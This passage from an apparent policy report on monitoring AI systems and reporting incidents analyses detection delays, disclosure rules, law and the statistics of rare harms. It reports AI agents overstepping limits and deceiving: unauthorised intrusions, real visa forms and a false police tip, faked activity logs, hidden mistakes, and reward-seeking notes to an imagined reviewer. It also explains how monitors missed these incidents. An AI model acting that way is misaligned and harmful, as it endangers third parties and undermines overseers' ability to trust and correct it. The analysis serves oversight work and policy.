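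The person on duty also needs the authority to stop the system before they are sure anything is wrong. Suppose wrong refunds would cost the shop $2,000 an hour, and having staff handle refunds costs $300 an hour. Stopping the agent during the investigation is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 15% chance (300/2,000) of being real. Someone who has to convince a manager first will usually wait until they are much surer than that. Turning off only refunds, while the agent goes on answering questions, costs less, so a weaker suspicion is enough to justify it.

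Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest repair, but only if someone kept a working copy of the right component. The shop's model and prompt had not changed in a week, so restoring an older model would not have helped. The shop needed the previous version of the order-lookup tool. Rolling back can also take time. OpenAI, for example, needed about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. And it doesn't reverse what the system has already done, so Ben would still have Ana's money.

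Developers can roll back training too. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

Finally, to reach the people affected, the shop needs to know who they are and have their current contact details. NIST's general guide to handling security incidents recommends assigning roles in advance to legal and public relations staff as well as engineers, according to a summary by Security Boulevard (2026). Otherwise, a letter to customers may be delayed for days while departments disagree about who should sign it.

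### Reviewer hours and alert fatigue

People who see many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or less carefully to the next one. This is called alert fatigue, and giving reviewers slightly too much work can easily cause it.

Suppose one person at a time checks the example assistant's most serious alerts, and each check takes 20 minutes on average, so the reviewer can handle r = 3 an hour. If a alerts arrive per hour, at random times, and some checks take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

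wait = a/[r(r − a)] hours.

| Alerts per hour | Reviewer hours needed per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 16 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 2.7 | 21.6 | 90% | 3 hours |

The provider in the last row has 24 reviewer hours a day and needs only 21.6, but alerts sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with so little spare time takes a long while to catch up. Even the reviewer in the second row, who is free a third of the time, would often miss OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm on its most serious alerts.

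Removing false alarms from a busy queue therefore shortens the wait more than one might expect. If the provider removed a tenth of the alerts in the last row, the average wait would fall from three hours to about 85 minutes.

Hurrying the checks would shorten the wait even more. If the reviewer cut each check from 20 minutes to 15, the wait in the last row would fall to about half an hour. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see a large improvement, even if the reviewer had begun to miss real cases.

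The reviewer also gets little practice at recognising a real case. If 2% of alerts are real, someone who checks 16 in a shift will see only false alarms on 72% of shifts. A provider can counter this by planting known cases in the queue, as described earlier, and by running drills in which staff stop a system, check that the off switch works, and contact the people affected.

### How long detection took in 2026

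The cases in the table all arose in testing or in a company's internal use. None of them involved a customer.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Response | Public disclosure | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI later extended its internal monitoring | 21 July | Unconfirmed |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | April (the earliest) | 24 July | Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July and began telling the organisations on 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
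| A fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | Anthropic told those affected by 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Visa forms on a live US government site | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | Anthropic told the government and cut off live internet access for internal tests by 9 October | 9 October | Apparently Anthropic, which reported them |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Anthropic told the police on 7 October and cut off live internet access by 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

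The report that the Hugging Face break-in went unnoticed for about a week is unverified. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives 21 July as the date of OpenAI's disclosure, and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe what OpenAI's models did. Neither account gives the day the break-in began or the day anyone noticed it, so they can't be used to work out how long detection took. The disclosure date can't be used as the detection date, because a company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it.

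OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It began on Thursday, 23 July, and by the next day it had found all three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. The earliest had happened roughly 12 to 16 weeks before, and almost all of that time passed before the search began. Claude's actions were recorded immediately in transcripts that Anthropic could search, but no detector had raised an alert that led anyone to them. Once Anthropic knew, it told the testing partner and the affected organisations within three days and the public within six.

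Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report. In one case, Claude had put harmful software in a public library, and the library's security systems removed it after about an hour. This limited the harm, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

The fourth intrusion took even longer to find. It happened in January, and Anthropic came across the transcripts containing it in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The delay was at least six months, and the last part of it occurred because the July search had left those transcripts out.

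The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It told the police that it might have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the submission until Anthropic contacted them 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic had detected the tip in late September. Anthropic therefore took about ten weeks to detect the tip and another one to two weeks to tell the police. The dates don't show whether a detector failed to flag the tip or a flag sat in a queue.

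The visa forms are harder to analyse without a discovery date. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic probably had not noticed the first by August, because noticing it would have given the company a strong reason to fix the test. The first form did no real damage, and catching it could have prevented the other 19.

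### Were these failures of coverage?

One explanation for the delays is that monitoring was absent or partial where the events occurred. The evidence for this is strong in the case of the Claude intrusions. In spring 2026, Anthropic built up its monitoring of agents its own staff used. It later acknowledged that this work had overlooked tests, especially those run with outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

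A sample can easily miss something this rare. The four intrusions involved seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of all runs with a perfect detector, it would have had only a 30% chance of finding any of them. With a 50% sample, the chance would have been 99%. Finding one would probably have prompted a wider search, as OpenAI's disclosure did.

Monitoring during the tests could have limited the harm as well as shortened the delay. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A system that alerted someone within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, and stopped the run within another 30, would have left the model much less time to do harm.

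However, full coverage would not have guaranteed detection. Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning would have missed only one incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. In this failure of sensitivity, the monitor examined the right transcript but wrongly concluded that nothing real was at stake, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

The police tip points to another weakness, because a monitor that checked every action against Anthropic's instructions to Claude might have found no violation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that these instructions barred Claude from logging in, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. To catch the tip, someone would have had to foresee that submitting a form could be harmful, or give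 the monitor a broader rule, such as flagging any message to a real person or organisation.

Incomplete coverage is also a plausible part of the explanation at OpenAI, which did not monitor all its training runs and internal work before the summer. The company told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened because it had lacked adequate controls to catch such behaviour and because its models had improved faster than it had predicted. The unexpected speed of improvement doesn't excuse the lack of controls, but it suggests why a company might put off monitoring an activity that had never caused trouble. A test environment with nothing valuable in it looks safe until a model can get out or someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

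Gaps in coverage explain most of the delay in finding the Claude intrusions and may explain part of the delay at OpenAI. For the visa forms and the police tip, there is too little evidence to tell whether a monitor was missing or was set up to detect the wrong thing.

### What the cases show about customer use

The intrusions are a poor guide to how often Claude harms customers or third parties in ordinary use. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target in what was supposed to be a simulation, and few customers ask for anything similar. It had also removed the safeguards that come with its public models, to measure what the models could do. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes that OpenAI's tests lacked such safeguards too. The three intrusions found in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched, but that rate doesn't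 apply to customers' conversations.

Anthropic reasonably considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, although its tests before release had not led it to expect the intrusions either.

The visa forms and the police tip are more relevant to customers. Filling in web forms is a normal task for agents, and a customer could easily ask one to practise on a copy of a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that the cases it covers had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions. These cases show that an agent may work around an obstacle when it should stop, even on an everyday task, but not how often this happens.

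The delays also do not carry over directly to customer use. Problems there may be found sooner, because live safeguards check the traffic and a customer may be watching. But they may also take longer to find or never be found, since a search like Anthropic's requires transcripts that still exist. The earliest of the three intrusions, the fourth intrusion and the police tip all took more than 30 days to find. If they had happened in customers' accounts and the provider had deleted its logs after 30 days, searching those logs would not have found them.

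### OpenAI's disclosure targets

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines for publishing future ones. They included cases of models hiding mistakes, inventing missing data and uploading files to public websites without permission. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, more than ten months before the public heard about it.

Under the new process, which Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it, and it then goes onto one of three tracks:

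- OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Larger investigations take longer. This track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them.

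The targets are clearly better than none, but they address a small part of the delay. If Anthropic had published the police tip within six business days of detecting it, the public would probably have learned of it only a few days sooner, and the preceding ten weeks would have been unaffected. A company could meet such a target every time and still take half a year to notice an intrusion. To show whether its monitoring was improving, it would also have to publish when each incident began and when someone first recognised it.

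The slowest track also covers many of the cases where outsiders most need information. If an agent has entered a company's systems, the company may need to change its passwords the same day, even if the investigation isn't complete. There should therefore be a separate, much shorter deadline for telling the people affected.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the environments in which developers test models.

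NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to deployers. It uses the US administration's term "super intelligence", but its definition of an agent is broad enough to include today's coding agents. Its ten practices fall into five stages. The last column of the table compares them with the cases above, all of which came before the guidance.

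| Stage | Practices | How they relate to the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and procedures ready | A strict list of permitted websites would probably have kept Claude off the real visa site. It would not have suited a test on randomly chosen pages. |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of most tests. |
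| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Anthropic stopped its security tests on the first day of its search. |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Anthropic resumed tests with outside partners under stricter rules. |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | The police heard about the false tip after 81 days. |

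As preparation, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, building ways to stop them quickly, and writing response plans for particular scenarios in advance, with software to enforce them automatically. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. They also recommend drills, criteria for scoring severity, and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. However, they leave severity scores to future work, so two companies may rate the same event differently.

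The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. Submitting real visa applications fits this definition well. The false tip probably fits too, even though Claude's instructions had not mentioned forms, because any sensible operator would expect an agent not to invent evidence for the police. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

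If an attacker directs the agent, for example with hidden text on a web page, the resulting action does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is useful for research because a model that oversteps by itself needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has tricked. It is much less useful to the person on duty, who can see that an agent is copying private files but not why. The first response should be the same in both cases, and investigators can classify the event later.

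Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does include coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so developers can ignore it. The 2026 cases give some support to the concern. Neither the police nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached knew what had happened until the company told them, so a reporting channel would have been of little use to them before then.

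Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could help another developer avoid the same mistake but could also help someone sue, because it shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Companies therefore have a reason to write less down or to describe an incident vaguely. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing a way to do so. Immediate notice would help the people affected, but developers would often have to give it before anyone knew the cause. Anthropic's first account of its intrusions, published six days after it found them, described them as mostly operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew some of its claims about what the models had believed and concluded that their reasoning had been biased and their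 behaviour reckless.

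## What laws require and who is responsible

The October 2026 practices are voluntary. Binding duties to monitor AI systems and report incidents come mainly from the European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most of the EU's duties depend on what a system is for. The state laws apply to developers that trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, so they cover only a few companies.

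### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest monitoring rules apply to high-risk systems. These include some AI in products such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The online shop's refund agent is not high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it even after it sent Ana's money to Ben.

| Who | What they must do | Applies from |
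|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan (Article 72) | August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73) | August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
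| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, suspend use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider at once about a serious incident (Article 26) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Article 55) | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

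Article 72 requires a provider to look for problems. The maker of hiring software would have to gather data, for instance from employers, and check whether the software still met the Act's requirements, rather than wait for rejected applicants to complain.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and the first report may be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues list the maximum times allowed under Article 73: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. These limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident,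 so a provider that takes 10 weeks to notice one has not missed a reporting deadline, although it may have breached Article 72.

The Act can also turn a deployer into a provider. Suppose a company uses the example assistant to rank job applicants, against the assistant's terms of use. Because the company has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system, so it must write a monitoring plan and report incidents. The original provider would normally have to share documentation, known limitations and technical access. However, the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes that duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company would then have to monitor the system without that help, while knowing little about how the model works.

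Duties for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the most capable models exceed. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

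National authorities receive most reports about high-risk systems. The AI Office receives them when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The office can inspect the company's premises, order it to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

### Which EU dates changed in 2026

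In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, days before they were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

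The delay covers the sections on classification, logging and deployers, but the duties to monitor and to report incidents are in a different chapter, in Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats these articles as applying to some AI in products since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So probably few providers, if any, have to follow Articles 72 and 73 today.

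A company that sells one copy of its hiring software before December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk rules. This exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged, but developers change AI software so often that many will probably lose it within a few years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

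The amendments also replaced a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring systems will have three months to use it before the high-risk rules take effect.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

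The larger developers must also publish safety frameworks that describe how they respond to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires no outside audit. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required one every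 year.

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
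- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Before adopting California's wording, New York planned to tie incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

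California requires very little detail in an incident report. According to the extract of the law published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The European Commission's template for incidents with general-purpose models has separate dates for when an incident started, ended and was detected, so a regulator could calculate how long each incident took to detect. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the template doesn't define "end date", so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

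### How definitions decide what regulators see

The table applies the definitions to five invented cases. The middle column assumes that the EU's high-risk rules already apply.

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software unlawfully gives lower scores to one ethnic group | Yes, as a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
| A chatbot's medical advice contributes to one death | Yes, if the system is high-risk or its model has systemic risk | Probably not |
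| An agent tries to delete a hospital's records, and a permission check stops it | No, because no harm followed | No |
| An agent deceives its developer and switches off its monitor, but nobody is hurt | Probably not | Possibly |
| Students who rely on an assistant gradually become worse writers | Probably not | No |

The deception category makes the state laws broader than the EU's in one respect, since it can cover an event before anyone is hurt. But its conditions are hard to meet, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the case in July 2026 and thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but the public did not then know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, and arguably not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest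 condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in caused limited financial damage and injured nobody.

Evidence of deception has since become stronger. A report by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

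Snow's reading is defensible, given how much the law requires. But judging whether an incident shows deception or a higher catastrophic risk requires details, and the developer has most of them. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should supply these details, but the law makes reporting depend on already having them. A developer that interprets the definition narrowly may never have to explain its reasoning. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

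### Forty years of medical device reports

US medical device law requires reports in a wider range of cases. Since 1984, manufacturers have had to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report after becoming aware of an event, but only five working days if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

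If a program that the FDA regulates as a device fails to warn a hospital that a patient is deteriorating, but a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer would probably have to report the malfunction. Under the EU's AI Act, the same event would not count as a serious incident, because the patient was unharmed.

At first, only manufacturers and importers had to report device problems, and they often had no way of knowing what happened in hospitals. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. They now have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. AI laws that rely on reports from model developers could miss problems for the same reason, since a developer may know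 even less about what happens in a customer's business than a device manufacturer knows about what happens in a hospital.

A significant change to an approved device can also require a new FDA review, but a manufacturer can get a plan for future updates approved in advance and then make those updates without a new review each time. The FDA can order studies of how certain higher-risk devices perform in use.

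Event reports are likely to miss a gradual decline in a program's accuracy, because each missed case may look like an ordinary difficult one. The FDA has no general rule requiring continuous measurement of every AI device's accuracy. This may help explain why the review that Dolin and colleagues cite found monitoring plans for so few AI healthcare tools.

### Published policies and outside review

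Companies also describe their own monitoring in published safety frameworks. Sidhu and colleagues compared the frameworks of 11 AI developers and marked each practice as explicit, vague or absent.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
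| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack testing | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ways to trace outputs or use after release | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The comparison covers only public documents and, as Sidhu and colleagues say, does not reflect everything the companies do. They found no mention of user monitoring at Anthropic, but Anthropic has investigated and removed accounts as a result of its work with Clio. They also rated OpenAI's monitoring of outputs as vague, although OpenAI has described its layered screening elsewhere. The figures are better evidence of what companies are willing to promise in their frameworks than of how well they monitor.

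Reviewers with private access can check more than the public can. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against its intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that do not appear in the public version. Public documents can therefore make a company's monitoring look better than it is, as well as worse.

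A company that invites investigators in can decide what they examine, and OpenAI set much tighter limits on METR's access after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. So they could describe in detail what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them weeks earlier.

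### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specify which data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

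Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. They want regulators to have the power to update the criteria and demand details. They also want reporting to cover models that companies use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

Matias and Zhang argue that rules should cover more than the largest developers. A threshold based on computing power does not account for how independently an agent acts, which tools it has or where people use it. LexBlog notes that SB 53, for example, does not require reports about models below its threshold. A small model with access to a company's payment system could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

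Extending the same duties to every small developer would have limited benefit, because those who publish open-weight models usually cannot see how people use them. In their work on managing the risks of agents, Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single party can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. Each party should probably be required to report what it can see, as Congress eventually required of hospitals.

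The reporting burden is a serious objection to wider duties, particularly for near misses. If a provider's checks block 100,000 agent actions a day, a rule covering all of them would require 1.5 million reports in 15 days. The medical device test would cut this number sharply because it covers only malfunctions likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and the details after they have dealt with the emergency. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. The EU has responded to complaints about cost by simplifying some paperwork for smaller companies.

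Keeping data for investigations is hard to reconcile with privacy. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers keep could mean storing more of people's conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed personal details from the data. A narrower rule could require a company to preserve the relevant logs as soon as it suspects an incident, but this would not help if the company had already deleted them.

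Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. California partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state can still share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The exemption protects companies' designs, but it may also keep other developers from learning about a weakness their own systems share. A regulator could help by publicly describing the fault and its remedy without including the company's name or code.

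GovAI proposes testing "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. Like the aviation scheme for near misses, these should exclude accidents and crimes, so that a company could not avoid paying for harm to a customer by reporting it first.

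## Why monitoring is harder when the tasks are not known in advance

The EU's monitoring duties depend mostly on what a system is for, and so do most detectors. A detector needs a description of the harm to compare its input with, such as a rule, a set of labelled examples or a question put to a language model. The harm also has to leave a trace in records that the monitor can read. Finally, someone has to know how often that trace appears when nothing is wrong. Without this baseline, an analyst who sees 40 flags in a day can't tell whether that is unusual.

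All of these are necessary. The provider's logs clearly show the letters that pressure tenants, but nobody has described such letters as a harm. The decline in students' writing is easy to describe, but it can't be seen in any single conversation.

A sepsis predictor has all three. Now suppose people start photographing their boilers' control panels and asking the example assistant why the heating keeps switching off. Very occasionally, the assistant tells someone how to bypass a safety cut-off, and the boiler later leaks carbon monoxide.

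| What a detector needs | Sepsis predictor | Assistant asked about boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the harm | The program fails to flag a patient who develops sepsis | Nobody has written one, because nobody expected the task |
| Trace | The patient's record, usually within days | The advice is in the logs, but the leak happens in someone's home, perhaps months later |
| Baseline | Sepsis developed in 7% of hospital stays in the Michigan study | Nobody knows how often people ask, or how many of these boilers would have leaked anyway |

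Hospitals that use an AI system for sepsis know what the system is for, even if they disagree about what counts as sepsis. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a specification of the system's operating conditions, and documented evidence. A provider of a general-purpose assistant can't fully specify those conditions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk management standards for AI predate such systems and were written for narrow ones. In several of the frameworks, the first step is to identify what the system is for.

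### How long the first detection takes

A simple formula gives the average number of real cases that a monitor detects:

detections per day = uses per day × harm rate × coverage × sensitivity.

Suppose the assistant gives the dangerous boiler advice in one of every 100 million conversations. Someone has thought of this harm and built a detector with a sensitivity of 50%, and the detector examines 60% of conversations. With 10 million conversations a day, the formula gives

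10,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03 detections per day.

The first detection therefore takes about 33 days on average. The harm happens about once every ten days, so by then it has happened about three times. If the cases arise independently and at a steady rate, the monitor has a 5% chance of detecting nothing in the first 100 days, during which about ten cases will occur.

The average number of harms up to and including the first one detected is 1/(coverage × sensitivity), or 1/0.3 = 3.3. This number doesn't depend on how many people use the assistant. With a tenth of the users, the first detection would take almost a year, but about three harms would still have occurred by then.

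If nobody has thought of the harm, sensitivity is close to zero. Another detector might flag the conversation by accident, perhaps because the user mentions gas. If that happens in one harmful case in 1,000, the first detection comes after an average of about 46 years and 1,700 harms. A coroner or a heating engineer would probably notice the problem much sooner, but only if someone connected the leak with the assistant.

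Even the 33-day estimate is optimistic, because a person still has to recognise that the flag is real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 200,000 false flags for every real one.

### What a clean record shows

If a provider checks many conversations and finds no harm, the harm may be absent or just rare. If n random conversations contain no harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval (the "rule of three").

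The rule follows from the chance that n independent cases are all harmless, which is (1 − p)^n if the true rate of harm is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful case.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day for 30 days and find no dangerous boiler advice. With n = 30,000, the upper limit on the rate is one in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, there could still be as many as 1,000 cases a day. Reviewers would have to read 300 million conversations without finding any such advice to lower the limit to one in 100 million, and that is all of the assistant's traffic for a month.

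The rule holds only if the sample is random, the cases are independent, the rate stays the same, and the reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they don't know that bypassing the cut-off is dangerous, the rule gives no useful limit. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for trials in which nobody reported a particular side effect, but also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients.

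Drug regulators also use the rule after a drug reaches the market. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that guidance tells companies to use the rule, rather than the rate of voluntary reports, to assign a frequency to a side effect first seen in general use. This can make a rare side effect look common. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had it, the upper limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. A high limit may therefore reflect a small study more than a dangerous drug, and a high limit for an AI assistant may likewise reflect a small test sample more than a dangerous assistant.

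### Estimating how much use is still unseen

The rule of three concerns a harm that reviewers can recognise. A provider may also want to know how much of its traffic consists of uses it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War, answers this with surprisingly little information. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh apply it to deployed machine learning in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026). If f₁ kinds of use appear exactly once in a sample of n cases, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is approximately

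f₁/n.

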